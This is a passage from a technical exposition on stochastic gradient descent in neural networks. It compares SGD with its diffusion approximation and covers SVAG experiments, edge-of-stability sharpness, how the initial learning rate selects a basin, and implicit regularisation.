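Full-batch oscillation changed the two-layer networks in ways that gradient flow could not reproduce. Large networks usually train with batch noise as well, so the comparison for them is between SGD and the diffusion. On standard image classifiers, the two mostly reach the same test accuracy. But SGD keeps the curvature along its path near a limit set by the learning rate, and the diffusion has no such limit built in.

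### The cost of simulating the diffusion

The simplest way to simulate a stochastic differential equation is to take many short steps. For the diffusion approximation, a step of length h is

θ′ = θ − h∇L(θ) + √(hη/B) C(θ)^{1/2} z,

where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers. Every step needs the full gradient and the gradient covariance C, which means a pass through the whole dataset. For a network with a million parameters, C has a trillion entries. And h should be much smaller than η, so a single SGD update turns into many such passes. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, knew of no earlier test of the diffusion on a deep network by conventional methods.

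An experiment that needs less computation sets h = η. This noisy gradient descent uses SGD's step size, but its noise is Gaussian with SGD's covariance, so it tests only whether the shape of the noise distribution matters. On CIFAR-10 with η = 0.8 and batches of 125, SGD reached a test accuracy of 89.4%, noisy gradient descent 89.3%, and gradient descent without noise 75.5%. With VGG16, a plain convolutional network, the accuracies were 86.8%, 86.5% and 80.9%, respectively. A residual network, in which blocks of layers add their output to their input, reached 82.3% with SGD and 82.5% with noisy gradient descent at η = 3.2 and batches of 500. Each of these experiments took about a week on one graphics card.

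Noise improved accuracy a great deal, but the shape of its distribution beyond the covariance made almost no difference, although it had mattered for the sine student. The experiment does not show whether step length matters.

### Two batches at every step

To reach the diffusion itself, Li and colleagues devised SVAG, short for stochastic variance amplified gradient. It replaces each SGD step with l shorter ones. For each short step it draws two independent batches, with gradients g₁ and g₂, and updates

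θ′ = θ − (η/l)(w₁g₁ + w₂g₂),

w₁ = ½(1 + √(2l − 1)), w₂ = ½(1 − √(2l − 1)).

The weights are 1 and 0 when l = 1, which is ordinary SGD, and 2 and −1 when l = 5. They always sum to 1, so the average gradient is correct. Their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large as SGD's. Without this amplification, l steps of size η/l would together have 1/l of the noise variance of one SGD step.

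For every l, SVAG has the same mean motion and noise covariance as SGD over the time of one SGD step, but the features that the diffusion leaves out shrink as l grows. The contribution of the squared mean steps falls roughly as 1/l. The third cumulant of the noise is (3l − 1)/(2l²) times SGD's, which is 28% at l = 5 and 5% at l = 32. SVAG's negative weights contribute to this decline. When l is large, each example is drawn often and each draw has a small effect, with about half of the draws moving the example's prediction in the direction that increases its loss, so the updates go both ways, as Brownian increments do.

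Li and colleagues proved that the averages of smooth quantities under SVAG and under the diffusion differ by at most K/l over any fixed training time, where K does not depend on l. Increasing l reduces this bound, so the learning rate does not have to be small. The theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that its gradients do not change too fast, and that SGD draws batches independently. Their experiments instead shuffled the data once per epoch, but test accuracy was similar under both sampling methods.

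Lowering η and B in proportion would not have worked, because it leaves the diffusion unchanged but need not bring SGD closer to it. Li and colleagues show that, if batches could contain fractions of an example, SGD would approach a process with jumps unless its noise was Gaussian to begin with. Fan and Wang's Poisson limit, which depends only on η/B, also has jumps.

### Agreement on standard classifiers

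SVAG with l = 32 needs 64 times as many batch gradients as SGD, so it is practical only if the results settle at moderate l, which they did. The main test used a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. The learning rate was 0.8 for the first 250 epochs and 0.08 for the last 50. The network had batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network using statistics of the current batch. For l from 1 to 32, validation accuracy closely followed SGD's throughout training.

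The agreement also held for a network four times as wide, for VGG16 with and without normalisation, for photographs of house numbers, and for learning rates that rose and fell repeatedly during training. Since SVAG removes both the long steps and the non-Gaussian noise, neither seems essential to the accuracy of these classifiers.

However, SGD and SVAG differed on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100 when the networks used group normalisation, which rescales signals within each image separately. The learning rate and batch size were again 0.8 and 128. Accuracy improved as l grew, so here the diffusion did better than SGD. SGD and SVAG also differed on CIFAR-10 when Li and colleagues raised the batch size to 1,024 and the learning rate to 6.4. This left the ratio η/B, and hence the diffusion, unchanged, but SGD performed worse than before.

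### When the mean step is too large

Li and colleagues explain the large-batch failure with a calculation for networks whose output does not change when all their weights grow by the same factor. Normalisation gives most of a network's weights this property. The gradient is then perpendicular to the weight vector, so every gradient step lengthens the vector. Weight decay, a penalty (λ/2)|θ|², shortens it.

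Let R be the average squared length of the weights once training has settled. Let G be the average squared length of the full gradient, and N the average variance of the batch gradient summed over all parameters. Apart from a negligible term, the lengthening and the shortening balance when

2λR = η(G + N) for SGD,

2λR = ηN for the diffusion.

As in one dimension and in linear regression, the diffusion lacks G, the squared mean step. For R, G and N to agree between the two processes to within a factor of c, SGD must satisfy G ≤ (c² − 1)N. With c² = 2, the noise variance must be at least as large as the squared gradient. One can check this necessary condition on an ordinary SGD run.

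It also limits the linear scaling rule, by which practitioners multiply the learning rate and the batch size by the same number κ. A larger batch reduces N but not G, so the rule eventually breaks. Li and colleagues prove that R, G and N cannot all keep the values the rule predicts, to within a factor of c, once

κ > c²(1 + N/G),

where N and G come from the run with the smaller batch. If N/G is 3 at a batch size of 128 and c² = 2, for example, the rule fails beyond a batch size of 1,024. In tests on several networks, this estimate came close to the batch size at which the test error began to rise. For the 32-layer network, it correctly predicted failure at 1,024.

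The more accurate diffusion corrects the drift, which restores the missing term. Li and colleagues doubt that this correction explains good generalisation, because SGD does worse where the term is large.

### The edge of stability

The calculation for R treats G as given. Oscillation at the edge of stability, where the sharpness hovers near 2/η under full-batch training, may keep the full gradient large late in training. Researchers call the rise in sharpness to this level progressive sharpening.

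An explanation by Damian, Nichani and Lee, which Liao and colleagues extend to SGD, is that the oscillation limits itself. Let x be the displacement along the sharpest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. Near the edge, one step gives approximately

x′ = −(1 + ηy)x,

y′ = y + η(α − ½βx²).

Here α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the sharpness varies with the remaining parameters. While x is small, the sharpness rises. Once y is positive, x changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. When x² exceeds 2α/β, the oscillation lowers the sharpness faster than descent raises it. Then y becomes negative, the oscillation dies down and the cycle starts again. This reduction in sharpness and the push towards lower curvature in stochastic learning flow both come from the third derivative of the loss.

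Gradient flow has no oscillation, so nothing stops the sharpness from passing 2/η.

### Batch sharpness

The quantity that Andreyev and Beneventano found near 2/η under SGD, whatever the batch size, is the batch sharpness. For a random batch with gradient g, whose own loss has the Hessian H_B, they define

batch sharpness = E[gᵀH_B g] / E[|g|²].

An SGD step changes the loss on its own batch by about −η|g|² + ½η²gᵀH_B g. On average, this change is negative when the batch sharpness is below 2/η and positive when it is above. In the earlier case of 99 flat examples and one steep one, the sharpness is 1, but the batch sharpness at batch size 1 is 100, because only the steep example has a gradient. The batch sharpness therefore reaches 2/η at η = 0.02, the noise limit.

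The two limits can differ. If two examples share a minimum and have curvatures 1 and 3, the batch sharpness is 2.8 and passes 2/η at η = 0.71, whereas the noise limit is η = 0.8. So the levelling near 2/η is mainly an empirical finding. Andreyev and Beneventano observed it in a fully connected network, a five-layer convolutional network and a 14-layer residual network, which they trained on 8,000 images from CIFAR-10.

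After an increase in the learning rate, the loss spiked, and the batch sharpness then settled at the new, lower threshold of 2/η. The full-batch sharpness also fell, but it had been below both the old and new thresholds, so it could not have triggered the spike. Lowering the learning rate let the sharpness rise again, but not to the level it reached when training used the lower rate from the start, so part of the effect of the early learning rate remained.

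Momentum, which adds a fraction μ of the previous step to the current one, changes the level at which batch sharpness settles. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that this level is 2(1 − μ)/η for small batches and 2(1 + μ)/η for large ones. At the common setting μ = 0.9, these are 0.2/η and 3.8/η, compared with 2/η without momentum. Momentum thus favours flatter regions when batches are small and sharper ones when they are large.

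### Which noise lowers the sharpness

Andreyev and Beneventano then tested whether gradient descent with added noise would also keep the sharpness below 2/η. They compared SGD with batches of 16 to three alternatives. The first added noise of equal strength in all directions. The second used only the diagonal of SGD's noise covariance, so the noise in different parameters was independent. In both, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, as it does without noise. The third gave every training example a random Gaussian weight at each step, and the sharpness levelled off well below 2/η, as it did under SGD.

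They conclude that standard diffusions cannot describe where SGD ends up, because these diffusions ignore how the Hessian varies from batch to batch. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because the noise that failed had lost much of SGD's covariance. Gaussian weights with the same mean and covariance as the weights in a random batch produce a Gaussian step with exactly SGD's mean and covariance. Li and colleagues use this form of noisy gradient descent, and took their method from the same earlier work.

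The full covariance C(θ) also contains information about the differences between Hessians, because it changes with θ. For two examples with losses 0 and θ², the noise variance is θ² only because their curvatures differ. The experiment does not test continuous time, since all three alternatives took steps of length η.

### The gap below 2/η

Liao and colleagues explain the lower sharpness under SGD by adding batch noise to the equation for x. Let σ² be the variance of this noise along the sharpest direction. For y to stay level on average, the mean of x² must still be 2α/β. Noise now supplies part of that oscillation, so the sharpness has to sit below 2/η, where the oscillation would otherwise die out. Setting the growth of x² to zero gives

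2/η − sharpness ≈ ηβσ² / (4α).

They tested this on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 with η = 0.01, so that 2/η = 200:

| Network | Full batch | Batches of 1,000 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | 207.8 | 207.4 | 190.8 |
| Convolutional | 202 | not given | 131 |

For the fully connected network, the gap to the full-batch value shrank with batch size as B^(−1.27) instead of the predicted B^(−1). Most of the discrepancy arises because the measured noise variance σ² fell as B^(−1.21). The product βσ² tracked the gap well across batch sizes. The absolute size of the gap was harder to predict, because it depends heavily on how one measures α.

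Only the variance along the sharpest direction enters the formula. This may explain why noise of equal strength in all directions failed in Andreyev and Beneventano's test. Such noise spreads its variance over many thousands of parameters, so very little lies along any one direction.

### Whether the diffusion limits sharpness

The same reasoning shows what the diffusion lacks. The push towards lower sharpness is proportional to the variance of x. With constant noise and η = 0.01, the one-dimensional formulas give these variances, in units of SGD's variance at a sharpness of 100:

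| Sharpness S | SGD | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 1.3 | 0.33 |
| 190 | 5.3 | 0.26 |
| 199 | 50 | 0.25 |

When sharpness is close to 2/η, a small further rise greatly strengthens SGD's push towards lower sharpness, and this stops the rise. Under the diffusion, the push weakens as sharpness grows, so progressive sharpening could continue past 2/η.

The noise in a real network is not constant, however. In *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026) point out that the noise covariance cannot be strictly proportional to the Hessian as a general law, because doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the covariance. Many analyses assume this proportionality, which would keep the strength of the diffusion's push constant. The paper measured curvature and noise variance along the 1,000 sharpest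 directions of single fully connected layers in trained networks, and found that the variance followed a power law in the curvature. The exponent was close to 1 with squared error but reached about 1.4 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, where it was always above 1. At an exponent of 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance.

Zhang and colleagues trace this to the Hessians of single examples. Near a minimum, the noise variance along a direction reflects the examples' average squared curvature, while the Hessian reflects their average curvature. From this they derive that the exponent lies between 1 and 2 wherever a power law holds and no example's loss curves downwards. With cross-entropy, examples with high curvature also tend to be steep along directions where the whole loss is steep. When Zhang and colleagues gave every example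 the same leading curvature, this link disappeared and the exponent fell towards 1.

If the noise grew at this rate as a direction sharpened during training, the diffusion would have its own mechanism for limiting sharpness, but a weak one. At an exponent of 1.4, doubling the sharpness from 100 to 200 would raise the diffusion's variance by only 32%, while SGD's would grow without bound. The measurements also compare different directions in one trained layer, so they do not show how the noise in a single direction changes over time. For squared error, the loss used in many of the sharpness experiments, the measurements suggest that the diffusion has no such mechanism.

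### Continuous equations that include the oscillation

Continuous time does not by itself rule out the edge of stability. Several recent models reproduce it for full-batch training by treating the oscillation as a variable alongside the parameters. In *Edge Flow*, Marion (2026) describes gradient descent as jumping between two points, w + xu and w − xu. The centre w drifts slowly, the unit vector u gives the direction of the oscillation, and x is half its width. With H and S the Hessian and sharpness at w, the three variables follow

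dw/dt = −½[∇L(w + xu) + ∇L(w − xu)],

du/dt = 2(H − (uᵀHu)I)u,

dx/dt = (S − 2/η)x.

The first equation averages the gradients at the two ends, which adds the push towards lower curvature. The second turns u towards the sharpest direction. The third makes the oscillation grow when the sharpness is above 2/η and shrink when it is below. When the sharpness is 10% above this threshold, the oscillation grows by a factor of 1.22 per gradient descent step, compared with 1.2 in the linearised algorithm. If x starts at exactly zero, it stays at zero and the model reduces to gradient flow.

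An earlier model, the central flow of Cohen and colleagues, follows only the average position. It is a gradient flow that cannot enter regions where the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and it calculates the oscillation needed at each moment to keep it out. Marion compared both models with gradient descent on a convolutional network, using 1,000 images and η = 0.02. Both tracked the loss and stayed close to gradient descent in parameter space. Edge Flow also reproduced the sharpness overshooting 2/η and swinging around it before settling, because x takes time to respond, whereas central flow holds the sharpness at the threshold from the start. According to *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026), averaging a third model over the time scale of these swings gives central flow. This third model represents successive positions as the ends of a moving rod.

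Edge Flow also takes little compute to simulate, about three times as much as gradient descent. When Marion used shorter steps for the centre, the loss no longer spiked as training reached the edge of stability, but the sharpness still settled near 2/η. The spikes therefore seem to come from following the centre too coarsely, and the regulation of sharpness does not depend on them. Marion leaves open how to extend Edge Flow to SGD.

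### Equal accuracy and unequal sharpness

SVAG's agreement with SGD is compatible with the evidence for the edge of stability, because the agreement is in accuracy, while the edge of stability concerns sharpness. Li and colleagues did not report sharpness along their SVAG runs, and two networks can have the same accuracy but very different sharpness. For example, if a network's output does not depend on the overall scale of its weights, halving all the weights quadruples the sharpness without changing the predictions.

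Li and colleagues also trained on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, with weight decay and a learning rate that dropped near the end, whereas the sharpness experiments mainly used small subsets and a constant rate. SVAG's results are therefore good evidence that the diffusion predicts the accuracy of common classifiers at moderate batch sizes, but weak evidence that it reaches the same minima as SGD. Measuring batch sharpness while raising l from 1 to 32 would test this directly, because any limit on sharpness that depends on overshooting should disappear as l increases.

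Both lines of work suggest that the diffusion fails at large batch sizes. In Marion's model, the oscillation accounts for most of the full gradient's length at the edge of stability. As the batch grows, N falls while this oscillation keeps G large, so the condition G ≤ (c² − 1)N eventually fails. That would fit Li and colleagues' finding that SGD and SVAG behave differently at a batch size of 1,024, although they did not check whether oscillation caused the difference.

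## Image classifiers: how the initial learning rate selects a basin

SVAG mostly reached the same accuracy as SGD, but that does not show that the diffusion and SGD reach the same basins. To study the basins more directly, researchers train image classifiers with different initial learning rates, finish every run at a small rate and compare the solutions. A moderately large initial rate leads to a better basin than a small one. It is less clear whether this comes from the longer steps or the stronger noise.

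### Telling two basins apart

Two runs can end in the same basin and still have different test errors. In *Learning Rate Annealing Can Provably Help Generalization, Even for Convex Problems*, Nakkiran (2020) constructed a problem with a single basin in which the learning rate still changes the test error. Each input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and a linear teacher labels it. Let a and b be the student's errors in its two parameters. The expected squared error on new data is ½a² + ½b². In a training set of three examples, there is a 75% chance that one of the inputs appears exactly twice. If (1, 0) appears twice, the training loss is ⅔a² + ⅓b².

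Suppose training stops once the training loss has fallen to a small value ε. The test error is 0.75ε if the remaining error is all in a and 1.5ε if it is all in b. Gradient flow shrinks a twice as fast as b, so it stops with nearly all its error in b. Gradient descent with η = 1.5 is exactly at the curvature limit for a, and each step multiplies a by −1 and b by 0. If we then switch to gradient flow, only a is left to reduce, and training stops with half the test error of gradient flow alone. The difference would vanish if both runs continued to the minimum.

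For deep networks, the usual test follows the error E along the straight line between two solutions. Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues (2024), in *Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?*, define the barrier between θ₁ and θ₂ as the largest value, for α between 0 and 1, of

E(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αE(θ₁) − (1 − α)E(θ₂).

The barrier between two points is the largest amount by which the error along the straight line joining them exceeds a linear interpolation between the errors at its ends. For example, ¼(x² − 1)² has minima at −1 and 1, and the barrier between them is ¼.

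A barrier near zero means that no ridge separates the solutions. A high barrier is weaker evidence that they are separated, because a curved path may go around it. For example, the points (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) both minimise ½(θ₁θ₂ − 1)². The curve θ₁θ₂ = 1 connects them at zero loss, but the loss halfway along the straight line between them is 6.2. According to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), such low-loss paths connect the solutions that training finds in practice. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, can also create a barrier between networks that make identical predictions.

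Averaging the weights of several networks is a related test of whether they share a basin. If they lie in one convex bowl, the averaged network's loss is no higher than the mean of their losses. If they lie on opposite sides of a ridge, the averaged network may land on top of it, as the average of −1 and 1 does in the double well.

### The narrow range above the convergence threshold

Sadrtdinov and colleagues mainly trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. They kept the learning rate constant for 200 epochs. Then they either fine-tuned the network for another 200 epochs at a rate small enough for convergence, or continued at the initial rate and averaged the weights from successive epochs.

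Normalisation can make a network's output independent of the length of its weight vector θ. The effective learning rate is then η/|θ|², which changes as the weights grow or shrink, even if η is fixed. To prevent this, Sadrtdinov and colleagues made all the trainable weights scale-invariant and kept them on a sphere of fixed radius.

They sorted the initial rates into three regimes from earlier work and divided the middle one in two:

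| Initial learning rate | Training at that rate | After fine-tuning at a small rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regime 1: below the convergence threshold | Converges to a minimum | Little change |
| Regime 2A: just above the threshold | Loss levels off above zero | Best accuracy, whatever the fine-tuning rate |
| Regime 2B: higher | Loss levels off at a higher value | Lower accuracy, which depends on the fine-tuning rate |
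| Regime 3: highest | Accuracy no better than guessing | Better than training from scratch at the same small rate |

In regime 1, accuracy rose with the initial learning rate. Fine-tuning at a smaller rate left the network in the same minimum, with almost no barrier and only a small angle between the weight vectors before and after. Fine-tuning at a much larger rate moved the network to a better minimum, at a large angle from the first and behind a barrier. This minimum was no better than the one training from scratch at the larger rate would have reached.

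Theory for two-layer linear networks describes similar jumps. According to the summary in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025), training converges steadily if η is at most 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial sharpness, and diverges if η is above 4/λ₀. In between, the loss first rises while the sharpness falls. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) applies a related idea to networks that learn a second task. In a diagonal linear network, large and small fine-tuning rates both led to an almost exact fit to the new data, but large rates erased more of the features that only the first task needed. The paper suggests that a small rate on the first task may make this forgetting worse by leaving the network in a sharper region.

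In regime 2A, fine-tuning the same starting network at the smallest and largest rates led to solutions that were close together, with no barrier between them and equally high accuracy. The averaged network was further away, but a straight line of low error still mostly connected it to them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues conjecture that SGD bounces between the walls of a basin whose floor contains only good solutions.

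The best initial rate, about 0.001, led to higher accuracy than any run in regime 1. Fine-tuning at the same small rate also reached worse solutions from a random start than from a network in regime 2A, so the initial rate had moved the network to a different basin. Early stopping, as in Nakkiran's example, is an unlikely explanation because fine-tuning ran until convergence.

In regime 2B, fine-tuning the same starting network at different rates produced solutions with growing angles and training-error barriers between them. There were mostly no test-error barriers, perhaps because one of the two solutions already had a high test error. These networks seem to sit above several basins, so the fine-tuning rate helps determine which one they enter. Adding 200 epochs at a rate from regime 2A before the final drop restored almost all of the lost accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore comes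 from the sudden drop from a high rate, which ordinary schedules avoid by lowering the rate gradually.

Training in regime 3 resembles a random walk, but it left some groups of weights with much smaller norms than others. Groups with smaller norms have a higher effective learning rate, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues suggest helps later fine-tuning at small learning rates.

The convergence threshold depends on how long training lasts. In a separate test, networks were trained at constant rates near the threshold until the training loss reached 0.001, for up to 20,000 epochs. The time needed rose steeply at rates above the threshold found with 200 epochs of training. Networks that converged had about the same test accuracy as those that started at the same rate and were then fine-tuned. So near the threshold, lowering the rate mainly saves time, and the initial rate already determines how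 good the minimum will be. Sadrtdinov and colleagues expect that training at the best initial rate alone would not converge in any realistic time.

The same pattern appeared with momentum, weight decay and randomly altered training images, and the best of these runs reached about 95% accuracy. It also appeared on two harder image datasets and in a vision transformer, a different type of network, trained with the Adam algorithm. The advantage of regime 2A was smaller for the transformer and for a small convolutional network.

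The initial rate also affected which features the networks learned. In an artificial task, each input had 16 features, any one of which was enough to determine the class. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested small networks on inputs that contained only one of these features. Networks trained at low rates were about equally accurate on every feature but had learned none of them reliably. In regime 2A, each network relied heavily on a few features, and overall accuracy after fine-tuning was highest. In regime 2B, accuracy fell on both single-feature and ordinary inputs. On CIFAR-10, networks from regime 2A relied most on details of intermediate size, which earlier work had linked to good generalisation. How the features a network learns relate to the basin it reaches remains an open question.

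Raising the learning rate increased both the step size and the noise, so these experiments do not show which of the two determines the basin SGD reaches.

### Keeping the noise while shortening the steps

In 2022, Mohtashami and colleagues tried to separate the effect of step size from that of gradient noise by using each batch several times in a row. Suppose k steps at the rate η/k replace one step at the rate η, and let σ² be the variance of the batch gradient. If each small step uses a new batch, the total noise variance is k(η/k)²σ² = η²σ²/k. If all k steps use the same batch, their errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the variance stays at η²σ², provided the batch's gradient error hardly changes during the k steps.

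They trained ResNet-18 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 in three ways:

- at a learning rate of 0.01 for 200 epochs;
- at 0.001 for 2,000 epochs;
- at 0.001 for 200 epochs, with ten steps on each batch, followed by ten epochs with one step per batch.

All runs used momentum and weight decay, and the learning rate fell tenfold three times during training. Averaged over three runs, test accuracy was highest with an initial learning rate of 0.01 and lowest with 0.001 and a new batch at every step. Repeating batches at the smaller rate closed only part of the gap. The pattern was similar on CIFAR-100. In another test without momentum or weight decay, the large rate was again better, and repeating batches gave no improvement. Mohtashami and colleagues conclude that stronger noise cannot replace longer steps.

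In *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021) had measured the loss of accuracy in a similar experiment. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with batches of 32, and tuned the learning rate separately for each number of steps per batch. Test accuracy was 93.5% with ordinary SGD and 88.8% with 16 steps per batch, even though the latter took 16 times as many steps in total. Ordinary SGD was still more accurate when they also tuned the length of training.

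These results seem to conflict with SVAG, which shortened the steps and kept the noise covariance without losing accuracy in most tests. The height example helps explain the difference. With η = 1 and one person per batch, a single SGD step moves θ all the way to that person's height. Ten steps of 0.1 on the same person move it only 65% of the way, because the slope shrinks as θ gets closer. In the long run, the variance of θ is then 0.48 times the variance of the heights, compared with 1 for SGD and 0.5 for the diffusion. Repeating batches therefore removes the extra spread from overshooting, much as the diffusion does.

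Splitting each large step into smaller steps on the same example also lets training stay at minima that SGD would leave. In the earlier case of two examples with losses 0 and θ², one SGD step on the curved example at η = 1.5 multiplies θ by −2, which drives SGD away from the minimum at θ = 0. Ten steps on that example at a learning rate of 0.15 multiply θ by about 0.03 instead.

But repeating batches also changes the average motion, in a way that the diffusion does not. For a batch with gradient g and Hessian H_B, k steps at the rate η/k move the parameters by approximately

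−ηg + (η²/2)(1 − 1/k)H_B g.

Since H_B g is half the gradient of |g|², the second term pushes the parameters towards places where the batch gradients are larger. On average, |g|² equals the squared full gradient plus the variance of the noise. The diffusion differs from SGD by a similar push, but only towards places where the full gradient is larger. With small batches, the variance is usually much larger than the squared full gradient, so repeating batches can disturb training far more than SVAG does. The lower accuracy is therefore evidence that long steps on each batch help, but it is not evidence that the diffusion would generalise worse than SGD.

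### A penalty on batch gradients

Smith and colleagues explain the benefit of large learning rates by a change in the loss instead of jumps between basins. Let an epoch consist of m batches with losses L₁ to L_m, each of which SGD uses once. If η is small enough, the average position of SGD after an epoch is close to that of gradient flow on the modified loss

L(θ) + (η/(4m)) Σₖ |∇Lₖ(θ)|².

The penalty arises because SGD takes only one step on each batch. That step changes the gradients of the batches that follow, and averaging over all possible orders gives every pair of different batches the same weight. Gradient flow on L includes these effects between batches, plus each batch's effect on its own gradient. SGD lacks this second effect, and subtracting it from gradient flow produces the penalty. Taking k steps of size η/k on each batch restores all but 1/k of the effect, so the penalty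 is 1/k as strong.

The penalty is the sum of (η/4)|∇L|², which is the correction for full-batch gradient descent, and η/4 times the variance of the batch gradients, which is roughly proportional to η/B. With small batches the variance term dominates, which would explain why runs with the same η/B often generalise equally well.

Smith and colleagues tested the theory by adding the penalty to the loss explicitly, with an adjustable coefficient λ in place of η. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 at constant learning rates for 6,400 epochs, with batches of 32 and no momentum. At a learning rate of about 0.002, the penalty clearly raised test accuracy. The best value of λ was about 0.016, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty.

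Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the highest test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the highest training accuracy. With the penalty at λ = 0.016, the same learning rate gave the highest accuracy on both. A penalty can therefore provide much of the benefit of large steps even when the steps are small.

The theory behind the penalty is much less well supported than the experimental result. It assumes that η times the number of batches per epoch is small, but this product was about 24 at the best learning rate. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is extreme and that higher-order terms may matter.

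The part of the penalty that depends on the variance also requires each batch to appear once per epoch. If SGD draws batches independently, only (η/4)|∇L|² remains. Yet in the SVAG experiments, test accuracy was similar with shuffled and independent batches. Either the variance penalty is not the main reason for good generalisation, or the noise from independent batches has a similar effect through a different mechanism.

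The penalty also cannot make training leave a minimum that fits every example, because all the batch gradients are zero there. It can only influence which exact fit training reaches. In full-batch training, the penalty cannot make training leave any minimum, because the full gradient is zero at all of them. Smith and colleagues say that their theory does not cover the oscillations that begin near instability, and they leave open whether these also help some networks generalise.

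Mohtashami and colleagues looked for such an effect without batch noise. They trained ResNet-18 at a rate of 0.001 for 20 epochs, then switched to full-batch gradient descent. When they raised the rate to 0.01, the loss spiked and the parameters moved off in a new direction. After 400 steps they lowered the rate back to 0.001, but the parameters kept to the new course. In the line test, the loss rose along straight lines from the starting point to early points on the new path but fell along the lines to later points. So although the run looks like an escape, it may not have crossed a barrier into another basin.

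*Taking a Big Step* (2025) proves, for a different kind of model, that large steps can prevent convergence to a minimum even without gradient noise. It studies denoising score matching, a method for training image generators in which the model with the lowest loss memorises its training data. Above a certain learning rate, neither SGD nor gradient descent on the expected loss can converge to that model.

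### Why a level loss can help

At rates above the convergence threshold, the training loss stops falling well before it reaches zero. Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues (2023), in *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features*, argue that networks improve during this phase even though the loss does not. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay but without momentum or data augmentation. Test error ranged from 12% to 35%, depending on the learning rate and its schedule. At large rates the loss levelled off early, but keeping the rate large for longer reduced the final test error.

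They prove that the loss can stay level in a model with one parameter. The student predicts xθ² and the correct label is x, so an SGD step gives

θ′ = θ + ηx²θ(1 − θ²).

This is a step of gradient descent on ¼(θ² − 1)² with the learning rate ηx². If ηx² is between 1 and 1.25 for every input and θ starts between 0 and 1, then from some point on θ crosses 1 at every step. The loss stays between fixed positive bounds, whatever order the examples come in.

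A level loss also keeps the noise from fading. With the squared loss and one example per batch, an SGD step is identical to a full-batch step with random changes to the labels. The total variance of these changes is 2n(n − 1)L, where n is the number of examples and L is the current loss. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore describe the slow movement during this phase by

dθ = −∇L(θ) dt + √(ηδ) J(θ)ᵀ dW.

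Each row of J is the gradient of the network's prediction for one training example, and δ is a constant proportional to the level of the loss. As in homogenised SGD, an average replaces the errors of individual examples, but here the average also stays constant over time.

This noise could simplify the network. In diagonal linear networks, noise biases training towards sparse solutions because random changes proportional to the weights tend to shrink them. Each column of J measures how strongly one parameter affects the predictions. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that the noise likewise shrinks the columns not needed to fit the data. In networks with ReLU neurons, it should leave fewer neurons active on each example and make neurons with similar roles align.

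Feature sparsity was measured by the share of neurons in a layer that were active and distinct from one another, averaged over the training examples. A lower share means sparser features. In a late layer of a 100-layer convolutional network, the share was typically 50–60% after training at small learning rates and 10–20% after training at larger ones. On CIFAR-100, test error was 60% after training at the small rate and 35% after training at a large one. It is still unknown whether the sparser features caused the lower error.

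This effect can be too strong. In a small regression problem, a still larger learning rate left the network too simple to fit all the training points. Sadrtdinov and colleagues, who measured sparsity by reliance on input features instead of active neurons, also found that it peaked in regime 2A and declined at higher rates.

Both the noise and the large steps seem to matter. When Andriushchenko and colleagues trained a diagonal network by full-batch gradient descent, the loss also levelled off, but the solution was much less sparse than SGD's and the test loss did not improve. They also simulated their equation for diagonal networks and small ReLU networks, using steps a tenth as long as SGD's. The loss and sparsity changed much as they did under SGD, while gradient flow produced no such simplification.

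However, the simulation set its noise level by multiplying the loss of a matching SGD run by a constant fitted for each problem. It shows that short steps can simplify a network if something else keeps the noise strong, but not that the diffusion would maintain that loss level on its own. SVAG closely matched SGD's accuracy during training at a large learning rate, which suggests that the diffusion can sometimes do so.

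## Whether the minimum reached at a large learning rate generalises better

Image classifiers did best at a moderately large initial learning rate and worse at still higher ones. The common advice to train with large steps assumes both that a large learning rate changes the minimum and that the new minimum has a lower error on new data. Most of the cases so far support the first assumption, but the second does not follow from it. In the model with two weights, large steps led to a flatter minimum with exactly the same predictions. In diagonal networks, they made the solutions of full-batch gradient descent worse.

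The usual argument that a large learning rate improves generalisation relies on flatness. At a large learning rate, SGD can stay only at a flat enough minimum, and many researchers expect flat minima to generalise well. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Wu and Su, 2023) proves versions of both claims for two kinds of network.

### Why SGD needs a small Hessian trace

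Take squared loss, batches of one example and a minimum that fits every example exactly. Let g be the gradient of the model's prediction for one example at that minimum. A small displacement δ from the minimum creates a prediction error of about g·δ, and an SGD step on the example gives

δ′ = δ − η(g·δ)g.

The Hessian H is the average of ggᵀ over the examples, so its trace, the sum of the curvatures in all directions, is the average of |g|².

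Now let δ be random, with mean square 1 in every parameter and no correlation between parameters. On average, one step changes |δ|² by

−2η tr(H) + η² E|g|⁴ ≥ η tr(H) [η tr(H) − 2].

The inequality holds because the mean of |g|⁴ is at least the square of the mean of |g|². If tr(H) is above 2/η, the right-hand side is positive and the mean squared distance from the minimum grows. A minimum can therefore be stable for SGD only if

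tr(H) ≤ 2/η.

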